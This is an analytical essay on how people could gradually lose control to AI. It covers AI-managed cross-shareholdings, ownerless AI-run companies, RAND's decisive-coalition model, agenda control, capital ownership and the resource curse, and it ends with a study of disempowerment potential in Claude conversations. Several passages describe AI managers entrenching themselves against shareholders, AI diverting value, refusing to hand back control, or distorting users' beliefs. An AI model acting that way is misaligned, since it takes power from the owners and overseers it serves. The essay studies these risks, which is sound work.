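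Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that the story is about ordinary misalignment. The owners lose because the management software doesn't serve the goals of its users and owners. She did think that having many AI systems could make things worse. Systems that serve different people might harm one another, as in a tragedy of the commons, and aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. Paul Christiano also largely blamed the disaster on a failure of alignment, and asked what would give such companies an advantage over rivals whose AI served their owners.

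Greenblatt later cited Kosoy's reply in arguing against Kulveit, who said it answered a slightly different claim. Kosoy and Christiano seem right about Critch's story as he wrote it, since he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training. Kulveit is concerned about AI that faithfully serves the company, in which case the software in a production web would obey perfectly and still no person would be in control.

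An invented example makes this more precise. Twelve companies each have factories and land worth $45 billion. Over the years, each buys 5% of every other company as an investment. Each company is now 55% owned by the other eleven, and people own the remaining 45%. A company's value, V, is its own property plus its shares in the others:

V = 45 + 0.55V, so V = 100

People own 45% of twelve companies worth $100 billion each. Their shares are worth $540 billion, the same as all the factories and land, so on paper people still own everything.

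But they have only 45% of the votes. If the AI managers of the twelve companies vote their shares for one another, they can keep themselves in office and never pay a dividend. Any one shareholder can still sell her shares, though perhaps not for much once buyers realise they will get no dividends. Shareholders as a group have no way to get at the companies' property. Company law limits some arrangements of this kind. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a majority-owned subsidiary vote its shares in its parent, but none of these companies owns more than 5% of another.

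The example works only if each AI serves its company. An AI that served the shareholders would ask them how to vote the 5% stakes, so people would control those votes again. Greenblatt would add that shareholders with good advisers would notice the pattern long before the twelfth company joined. They might, but each purchase would look like a sensible investment, and no single purchase would give control away.

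### Could an AI own property?

The most obvious recipients of control would be AI systems that could keep what they earn. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead owners to allow this, since an owner who already lets her AI earn money without oversight gains nothing by letting it keep the money. He thinks people might grant AI systems property for another reason, such as sympathy.

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person who can own property. In the US, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids government bodies to recognise it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

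A company can own property, however, and an AI can run a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow someone to found a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. This might not work everywhere, because many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. But legislators who want to keep property under human control would have to address ownerless companies as well as AI personhood.

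Davidson's notes briefly mention companies made up only of AI systems that can own property, make profits and lobby governments. He would want a human to be the ultimate owner of such a company unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

Even if AI systems could earn wages, Davidson doubts that they would save much. Anyone with enough computing power can make more of them, so competition should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them. One critic replied that the same argument would prove that companies can never grow, since competition also pushes their revenue towards their costs. Yet some companies earn a little more than they spend, invest the surplus and build a lasting advantage.

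The critic has a point, because a small surplus can grow quickly. An AI that earns 2% more each month than it costs to run, and spends the surplus on copies of itself, doubles in number about every 35 months. But the copies compete with one another for work, which pushes pay back down towards running costs. The critic also worried that a machine's income would be as hard to tax as a corporation's, because a machine can easily blur the difference between its own consumption and its business expenses.

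An AI can take resources without legally owning them, though. In the strongest case Davidson could make against his own view, people who want to compete have to use AI systems that deliver a tiny bit of value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own goals. The people remain the legal owners throughout. But those systems are misaligned, even though they don't seek power.

An obedient AI that owned property would only be managing it for someone else. It could become a real owner if its principal wanted to give it property to use as it liked. In the same discussion, a defender of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues worried that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI systems and hand them power, even if they knew how to build other kinds. No progress in alignment would prevent this, because people would be giving up the power voluntarily.

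### How RAND counts who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to track such shifts in control without first determining the AI's goals. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

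A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three ways AI can reduce human agency. Organisations can remove people from decisions, add AI systems to the groups that decide, or let AI choose which options those groups consider.

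If two members of this illustrative five-person committee leave, any two of the remaining three can decide, so power is more concentrated but still held only by humans. The next table shows what happens if all five stay and the committee gives votes to AI systems.

| AI members added | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Made up only of humans | Made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
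| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

With four AI members, the five humans can still win a vote on their own, but only if they all agree. With six, the AIs can win without any human support, while the humans need at least one AI vote. No single appointment looks like a handover. The number of votes needed to win rises as AI members are added, so someone who watched only that number might think power was becoming more widely shared.

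The table also shows that counting members isn't enough to identify who holds power. If all six AI members vote as the chairwoman tells them to, she controls seven of the eleven votes and holds the power, even though AIs hold most of the seats. If each AI instead represents a different absent citizen, the committee might be more democratic than before. Counting members is therefore a better measure of control than of power, and it can't distinguish total disempowerment from power concentration without a record of whom each AI serves.

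*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents. It lists important outcomes, such as a payment reaching a client's account, and identifies the minimal groups that could bring about each one in a given state of the system. If one agent is enough, that agent has unilateral authority over the outcome. If every minimal group has two or more members, those members have to act together. The owner of the hammer factory could use this method to check whether her purchasing AI can sign a contract alone. She might find that it can't sign contracts but can move money, a difference that a single overall score for "human involvement" would hide.

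### The end state in the model

In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest treating this state as the point of irreversibility and monitoring how far a society is from it.

The clearest case is a dictator, who is decisive alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that, except in the very simplest cases, no method of combining preferences satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which rules out dictators. A common proof shows that if a method satisfies all the other conditions, its decisive coalitions can keep shrinking until one member decides everything. Neither the theorem nor the proof shows that real institutions are moving toward dictatorship, or how likely they are to reach it.

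The definition also covers some harmless cases. In a club of five people where every decision needs all five votes, the whole club is the only minimal decisive coalition, and it is decisive for every choice, yet nobody has lost anything to AI. The end state is alarming only if the coalition contains few or no humans and nobody can undo the arrangement.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to take control back from AI. The AI systems in control might decide not to return it. People might have lost the skills to take over. And AI might be embedded so deeply in so many decisions that removing it would be very costly and complicated. Only the first requires AI systems to refuse a request. The other two could turn delegation to an obedient AI into a hand-off, as they did at the hammer factory.

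*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two quantities that a monitor would want to know: how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under foreign occupation might score low on the first and fairly high on the second, if it has a good chance of regaining independence. A rich country that relies on AI for everything might score high on the first and low on the second, because its ministers can still change any policy this year but are training nobody who could run the country without AI.

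### Choosing the options

In the RAND model, the third way AI can reduce human agency is agenda control. Boudreaux considers it the most subtle, because the AI shapes which options people see without ever casting a vote, and they may never learn what it left out.

A simple example shows how much power this can give. Three voters have $100 to divide, and someone without a vote proposes how to split it. She wants the money for herself, and each voter accepts any offer that gives him more than he has now.

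| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 40 | 55 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Fourth | 0 | 6 | 1 | 93 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and after five votes the proposer has nearly everything.

These voters are short-sighted, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that foreseeing the later proposals may not protect them. In their model, an odd number of voters face an agenda setter who doesn't vote and makes her proposals as the process goes along. Everyone knows everyone's preferences. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever she starts, if roughly the following condition holds. For every outcome other than her favourite, there is another that both she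 and a majority prefer. Problems like dividing money meet this condition.

If an AI with its own aims set the agenda, it could take nearly all the power from people even if they kept every vote. An aligned AI has no preferred outcome other than its principal's, so the same power would go to whoever instructs it. Agenda control is therefore a serious danger for most people, but a weak explanation of how everyone could lose power.

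Companies have reasons to invite this kind of influence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, written with the consultancy TCS, recommends using AI to generate the options from which managers choose. It reports better results across several industries, though TCS sells AI services and so has an interest in that conclusion. Executives then become responsible for designing the settings in which others decide, and for defining when staff must follow the AI's suggestions and when they can override them. An executive who does this well keeps control at a higher level, but if she lets the AI design the settings too, she gives up much more control than she may realise.

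Influence may also build up without anyone intending it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates people who choose among actions while an AI adviser suggests whichever it estimates to be most valuable. Each suggestion nudges people only slightly, but it also changes the action's later value, and over time people lose some of their range of choices. The paper proposes that AI systems estimate their users' future agency and avoid suggestions that would reduce it. The simulation shows that helpful advice can narrow people's options, but the result depends on the assumption that suggestions change the value of actions. It also doesn't show who, if anyone, gains from this.

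### What would people measure?

Boudreaux names three trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test models for dangers such as cyberattacks.

The rate at which people override AI is the easiest of the three to misread. If an AI gets 10% of cases wrong and the staff catch 80% of its mistakes, they override it in 8% of cases. That rate falls to 0.8% if the AI improves until it gets only 1% wrong and the staff stay just as alert. It also falls to 0.8% if the AI doesn't improve and the staff pay so little attention that they catch only 8% of its mistakes. A company would have to plant some errors to find out which had happened.

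The time people have to approve a decision is a better sign of lost control, since someone with four seconds can't do much to evaluate it. But an owner who has freely delegated small decisions might approve none of them and still control the important ones.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the committee above, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would allow four AI members but not six. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise needed to do so. This second recommendation seems more valuable, because an organisation can meet a quota with a person who approves everything, but it can't fake a test in which its staff run the purchasing department without AI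 for a week.

These measures are useful for this dispute because they don't depend on AI being misaligned. But they would give the same warning about an owner who was letting a trusted AI enrich her as about a minister who could no longer change anything. To distinguish the two, auditors would also have to ask who could redirect the money and have those people try.

### If every AI had a named person to obey

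If every AI had to serve a particular living person who could change its instructions, no AI could serve a company, a ministry or a mission as such. That would rule out Kulveit's institutional route. The twelve companies would have to vote their shares as some person wanted. The AIs in the production web would also have to follow some person's instructions, as would any AI that set an agenda or sat on a committee. None of these could take power from everyone unless some AIs disobeyed.

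This would have the drawback that Kulveit pointed out. Governments would have to name the person whom their AI systems obeyed, and a state whose tax authority and army obey one person is a dictatorship. So the simplest way to stop power from passing to institutions would be to concentrate it in a few people. Naming a group and requiring its members to vote would be safer, but it would bring back the problem of the ten officials.

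Control could still pass to something that is not a person in a few ways. People could give property to AI systems because they thought the systems deserved it. An AI could also keep following its principal's instructions after she died, which would turn her fortune into something like the seed trust unless somebody else took charge of it. Courts have long limited how far into the future the dead can tie up property, and obedient AI would give courts more reason to do so.

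In the most serious route, people lose power without anyone or anything gaining it. If every owner had to reinvest every quarter, as the factory owner does, all of them would lose their power by following good advice from obedient AI systems. This could happen without misalignment, but only if competition never eased and spending on anything except growth carried a lasting penalty.

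## Would owning the capital keep people in charge, and how many of them?

An obedient AI system earns money for whoever owns it. If people own the machines, the land and the companies, they might keep deciding what the economy produces even after they have all stopped working. Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. His critics mostly accept that wages will disappear, but they doubt that owning property would protect people's influence for long.

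His argument has four steps:

1. When people lose their wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, and by default those owners are human. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people.
2. The owners don't have to be good investors, because superhuman AI can invest for them.
3. If AI systems do earn wages, competition keeps the wages close to running costs.
4. If AI systems earn more than that anyway, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give it to people.

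The third step matters because an AI that spends all its pay on running itself has nothing left to save, or to spend on things that people don't want. One critic replied that monkeys could have reassured themselves with the same argument, since humans can also multiply until they earn only enough to live on. Davidson answered that the human economy produces nothing for monkeys, whereas an automated economy would still produce things for the people who owned it. That answer depends on the first step, because monkeys never owned the economy.

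### Where the income goes

The first half of that step, that income moves from workers to owners, has good support in economics. In rich countries, the owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's blog, explains why the share has stayed in that range and why full automation would change it. A carpenter gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two, so when tools accumulate faster than workers, the return on each tool falls and wages rise. Once machines can do all the work, additional machines stay useful without more workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100%.

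Economists often describe this with a formula for capital's share of income:

aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, and a sets the starting share. r is negative if machines and workers complement each other, and positive if machines can easily replace workers. In the table, the share starts at one third, and capital grows while the number of workers stays fixed. The two values of r are only illustrations.

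| Capital per worker | Capital's share if r = −1 | Capital's share if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 83% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.05% | 94% |

The evidence so far favours a negative r. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the US. Labour-saving inventions have kept the owners' share from falling as it does in the middle column. So the last column describes a change that hasn't happened yet, and past stability in the share gives workers little protection if that change comes.

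None of this shows that the owners would remain human, or that owning would still mean deciding.

### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humans who live off an AI economy to the aristocrats who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had nearly all the capital and ran the governments. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force at best, even though factories and railways needed enormous investment and people who already had capital should have done very well. In many countries they declined without any violence.

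Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost partly because capital changed. Factories earned more than farmland and were much easier to multiply. An aristocrat could in principle have sold his land and bought a share of everything new, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which hardly needed his money. A mill owner could start with a small loan and pay for a second mill with the first one's profits.

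Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists everything a site was worth. A field's yield changed little from year to year, so landlords could set a farmer's rent to take nearly all of the surplus. But they didn't know how much a factory would earn on the same field. If they set one rent for everybody, the most productive tenants kept what they earned above it. Millidge expects AI agents to gain in the same way from using human-owned capital, even if the owners act together as a monopoly.

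Millidge thinks a small leak of wealth to newcomers would be enough to erode the original owners' share. If 1% of all wealth passes from the original owners to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners have 0.99^n of the total after n rounds, which is half after 69 rounds. If the leak comes only out of newly created wealth, and the economy doubles each round, the same loss takes about 138 rounds. Millidge guesses that incumbents capture less than half of the value from growth, so he expects the decline to be much faster.

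But the aristocrats lost their position to other people. The example would predict total disempowerment only if the newcomers were AI agents that kept their own earnings, and Millidge himself sees little economic reason to build these rather than AI that strictly follows human instructions. He expects them to appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. If AI systems stay aligned with their owners, the wealth that old fortunes lose will go to founders and fund managers. The Industrial Revolution is therefore only weak evidence that no humans will remain in charge, though it is decent evidence that today's rich may lose their position.

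Millidge also accepts that nearly everyone might live much better than today while the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. As he says, a modestly rich person with a country house probably lives better now than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago.

### Shares that people aren't allowed to buy

In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit raised Millidge's point that it is hard to invest in a whole economy while it is being transformed. Davidson replied that AI could pick investments for people, much as venture capitalists do now, and that this would fail only if the AI was badly misaligned.

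Another participant pointed out that good advice doesn't help people who aren't allowed to follow it, and wrote that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The laws that prevent this mainly exist to protect consumers, so people can miss the biggest gains even if no AI misbehaves. A third participant replied that the same rules would exclude AI systems at least as strictly. The second participant suggested that the few AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and multiply their advantage, but didn't convince the third that they would outgrow people with the same access and AI help.

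Davidson concluded that such barriers favour whichever humans are allowed to invest. He seems right, and the barriers may be getting more important. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Outsiders find it hard to assess a firm whose value lies in secret technology, so small investors on a public market will pay less for it than a large investor who can examine it first.

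Kulveit also argued that people would depend more on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson didn't see how this differed from today, because property already depends completely on the state. The difference is that a worker whose savings are taken can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. If a government had a 1% chance each year of confiscating people's capital, the chance that it did so at least once in 50 years would be about 39%, and people without wages couldn't earn it back.

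To make people less dependent on yearly payments, Davidson suggests that the government tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest. This would provide an income but wouldn't preserve anyone's influence, because people who withdraw all their interest never add to their capital. If the economy grows 10% a year, their share of it halves about every seven years.

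### Holders whom no human controls

The growth-gap formula from the race between two AI companies also works for wealth. If humans own 99% of everything, and non-human holders own 1% but grow faster by g a year, the two sides are equal after:

ln(99)/g years

Non-human holders who start with a hundredth of all wealth would own half of it in about 92 years if their wealth grows five percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and in about 23 years if the gap is twenty points. Starting with a ten-thousandth would only double the time, to about 184 years at a five-point gap.

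This calculation requires holders whom no human controls, such as a trust run by AI trustees who follow a dead founder's instructions. A fortune that an aligned AI manages for a living owner counts as human wealth, however fast it grows. The non-human holders' wealth must also keep growing faster than people's. People with equally good AI advisers can earn the same returns, so the gap would have to come mostly from what people spend. If everyone earns 50% a year and people spend a tenth of that income, their wealth grows 45% a year, while the wealth of holders that spend nothing grows 50%.

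A government that could find such holders could easily stop them. In the same example, a 10% tax on their earnings closes the gap, and under Davidson's 50% tax their wealth grows 20 percentage points a year more slowly than people's. So it matters whether they could disguise their income, as one of his critics feared.

Even without a tax, some people could save all their returns too. The next table divides wealth among three groups. Non-human holders start with 1%, a small group of these savers starts with 30%, and everybody else starts with 69%, but their wealth grows five percentage points more slowly.

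| Years | Non-human holders | People who save everything | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| 46 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| 92 | 3% | 95% | 2% |

The non-human holders never overtake humans as a whole. They do overtake everybody outside the saving group, but most of what those people lose goes to other people. Ordinary self-interest can concentrate power in this way. The savers don't have to seize anything or agree on a plan, as long as each of them prefers building a larger fortune to spending it.

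However, the savers have to keep saving. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that the people who would end up owning nearly everything are those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. In the past, fortunes have shrunk because somebody eventually spent them. A founder who wants her fortune to last can put it in a trust that forbids her descendants to spend it quickly. The essay predicts that such family trusts, along with charitable ones, will receive a growing share of all income. US law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

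This supports the pessimists' case more than Millidge's aristocrats do. If competition among human owners favours those who make their money hardest for anybody to spend, the "people who save everything" could gradually be replaced by trusts that no living person can redirect. This could happen even if every founder acted freely and every AI obeyed. How far it went would depend on how strictly the law limited such trusts.

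Some owners might also give their wealth to AI on principle. A LessWrong commenter on Millidge's essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, argued that peaceful disempowerment wouldn't necessarily be bad if AI agents deserve to control the future as much as human children do.

### Who owns the capital today?

The savers in the table are invented, but the real starting point is also very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

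If every kind of wealth became equally productive, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. But homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to automated production. The essay therefore uses 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle, before counting any further gains from saving more or investing better. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In a 2022 model cited in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo likewise showed that automation can increase wealth inequality because capital owners receive more of the gains.

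The owners may also live in only a few countries. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, separates the ordinary return on robots from the profits on the AI itself, which foreign companies may own and can easily move. A country that owns its AI mainly faces inequality at home, which it can address with progressive taxes and wealth taxes. A country that imports AI slowly loses ownership of its capital to foreigners, whom a tax on its residents' wealth doesn't reach. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests that even the elite of a country without its own AI could lose most of their influence.

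Poor countries would find it harder to catch up as well. Since around 1950 they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If nobody needed workers, that advantage would disappear, and income per person would roughly follow how much capital each country had at the start.

### Could the owners support everybody else?

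If Greenblatt is right that a few humans in control could cheaply keep everyone else alive, most people would live on a basic income from those few. His opponent in the LessWrong discussion doubted this was desirable, because he expected power to end up with one to three people, possibly company heads who never died. Greenblatt had already said that a typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring.

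Greenblatt's figure of 1% of world output buys only a basic diet. The next table shows what more generous support would cost for a population of 8 billion:

| Support per person per day | Share of today's output | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| $0.34 | 1% | 0.1% |
| $3 | 9% | 0.9% |
| $10 | 29% | 3% |
| $34 | 99% | 10% |

Economic growth would make even generous support cheap, unless demand from AI raises land and energy prices so much that the same money buys much less.

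A growing population could change this. One participant in the discussion with Davidson thought oligarchs could easily afford to keep humanity alive if people reproduced slowly, but that a welfare system with no limit on births would attract abuse, such as people registering barely viable embryos to collect payments. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be cheap even if each person could have eight children, though he agreed that stricter limits would eventually be necessary. If every woman had eight children, the population would quadruple each generation and be about a million times larger after ten generations.

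Competition between states is a more immediate threat. However affordable the payments are, the state has to raise the money, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that automation will make capital harder to tax. A fully automated factory could be built almost anywhere because it wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, and faster growth would let owners shift their capital sooner. Suppose an investor with equal amounts in two countries sends all her new investment to the one with lower taxes. She would have twice as much there as in the other country after around a decade at a 5% annual return, or in less than a year at 100%. The country that attracted the most capital might then outgrow all the others combined and be too strong for them to punish.

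Landowners can't move their land abroad. About 5% of world income comes from natural resources, according to the essay. If output grew tenfold and that share stayed the same, governments could tax all of this income and give everyone in the world about $17 a day without driving any capital away. They would have to share the money across borders, which seems unlikely, and the tax wouldn't reduce inequality much. Still, the calculation suggests that competition between states wouldn't make basic support impossible. Whether people got it would depend mostly on whether those in charge wanted to provide it.

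### The intelligence curse

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect states and companies to stop looking after people whose work they no longer need. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which economists use to explain why many countries rich in oil or minerals treat their citizens badly.

One sign of it would be a change in where governments get their money. Drago and Laine report that taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to push other countries towards the Norwegian and Saudi figures.

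*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for humans and would rather steal than trade, and finds that it might still treat them tolerably. If it has rivals, people can flee to them. If it has no rivals but is patient, it gains more by taking part of what people produce each year than by ruining them. If it has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. All of these protections require people to produce something worth taking, so a human ruler with a fully automated economy would have less reason to spare people than this AI would.

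### What oil did to democracy

Oil states offer the best available test of the idea that rulers who don't need people's work stop answering to them. In *More Oil, Less Democracy*, Tsui (2011) used differences in when countries discovered oil and how much they found. Geology determines much of this variation, which makes it a better test than simply comparing oil states with others. He found that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. The effect was larger where oil was better and cheaper to extract. It was less certain when he measured oil per person, which fits the theory poorly, since whether a ruler can do without taxes should depend on how many people he has to pay for.

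Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such effect. They suspected that oil states differed from other countries in lasting ways that earlier studies had missed, so they collected data from 1800 to 2006 and followed each country over time. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that this reliance might have harmed democracy in at most eight.

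*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil made no clear difference. After about 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of it per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Most of the 53 countries did become slightly more democratic, but other countries improved much more over the same period, a difference that Haber and Menaldo's count of individual countries couldn't show.

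Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments began to receive the oil money. Foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the oil in the 1970s. If they are right, the size of an AI industry matters less than whether rulers can fund themselves from it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But the tax would itself give governments an income that doesn't come from citizens' work.

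Existing democracies did much better. Tsui says in his own summary, *More oil, less democracy* (Naked Capitalism, 2011), that oil discoveries had essentially no effect on them and that the damage occurred in countries that weren't already democratic. Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its government now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No oil state has been able to do without its people entirely, so democracies could be more fragile under full automation than they were with oil.

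Autocracies have also varied in how much their people benefit from resource wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich states spend money on the public when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once a government had AI surveillance and armed drones.

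*Capital in the 22nd Century* is more hopeful. It suggests that people whose work nobody needs can still have power because they can destroy things, and that a society could deliberately keep some of this power widely spread. It compares this to going to the gym to stay fit after physical work disappears. But a ruler with a robot army would have every reason to take this power away, so people would have to arrange to keep it while the ruler still needed them.

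*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That finding fits power concentration better than total disempowerment.

The best outcome might look like a richer Norway. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of such a society from the blog No Set Gauge. Everybody there would live very well, and perhaps forever, but the society would be more unequal than Norway and would hardly ever change. Someone without much capital would have an income for life but no chance of affecting the wider world.

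## How much deciding has been handed over so far?

The owner of the hammer factory let an AI make many of her company's decisions for several years before she lost control. The number of decisions AI makes therefore measures only delegation. To tell whether people have lost control, we also need to know how closely they check the AI's work and whether they could go back to doing it themselves. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies published a lot of data on delegation, less on checking, and very little on whether people could resume the work.

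### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

The first large study of the subject concerns private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

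A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An AI might cause this by wrongly telling her that a forest is scrubland, pressuring her into thinking that its wildlife doesn't matter, or writing a letter in her name that misstates her view.

Situational disempowerment is different from the loss that Greenblatt and Kulveit argue about. A billionaire whose AI convinces him that he is a prophet is situationally disempowered, even though he can still spend his money however he likes, while a laid-off worker who understands what has happened to him is not. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. People who use satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without becoming situationally disempowered.

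Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but it does no harm if she acts in his interest. They looked for three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
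- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. In severe cases she does so systematically.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a relative. In severe cases she hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

Claude itself did the rating. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

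| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion comes closest to delegation. Moderate and severe cases together made up just under 1% of conversations.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". There were about 53 moderate cases of action distortion for every severe one. If the model had wrongly rated 2% of the moderate cases as severe, that could account for all the severe ones.

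Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5% on the chart in Anthropic's summary), but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In about one conversation in 2,500, the user seemed unable to function without the AI. Of the study's findings, this is the closest to handing over decisions, since such a user would struggle to take them back.

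Some users evidently acted on what Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had done things they regretted in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and later felt that the words weren't theirs. The true figures are probably higher, because people don't always return to report the harm. Users asked Claude what to do or write and usually accepted the answer. In most of these conversations, Claude hadn't pressured them.

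Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and their reasons for rating may have changed as Claude made fewer simple mistakes. But the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase.

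The study covers one company's consumer product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person hands over a few more decisions each month. Data on that would be the most useful for testing a theory of gradual loss.

### Users liked it

Users' ratings were more often thumbs up in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than in conversations overall. The share of thumbs up fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. But it was above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

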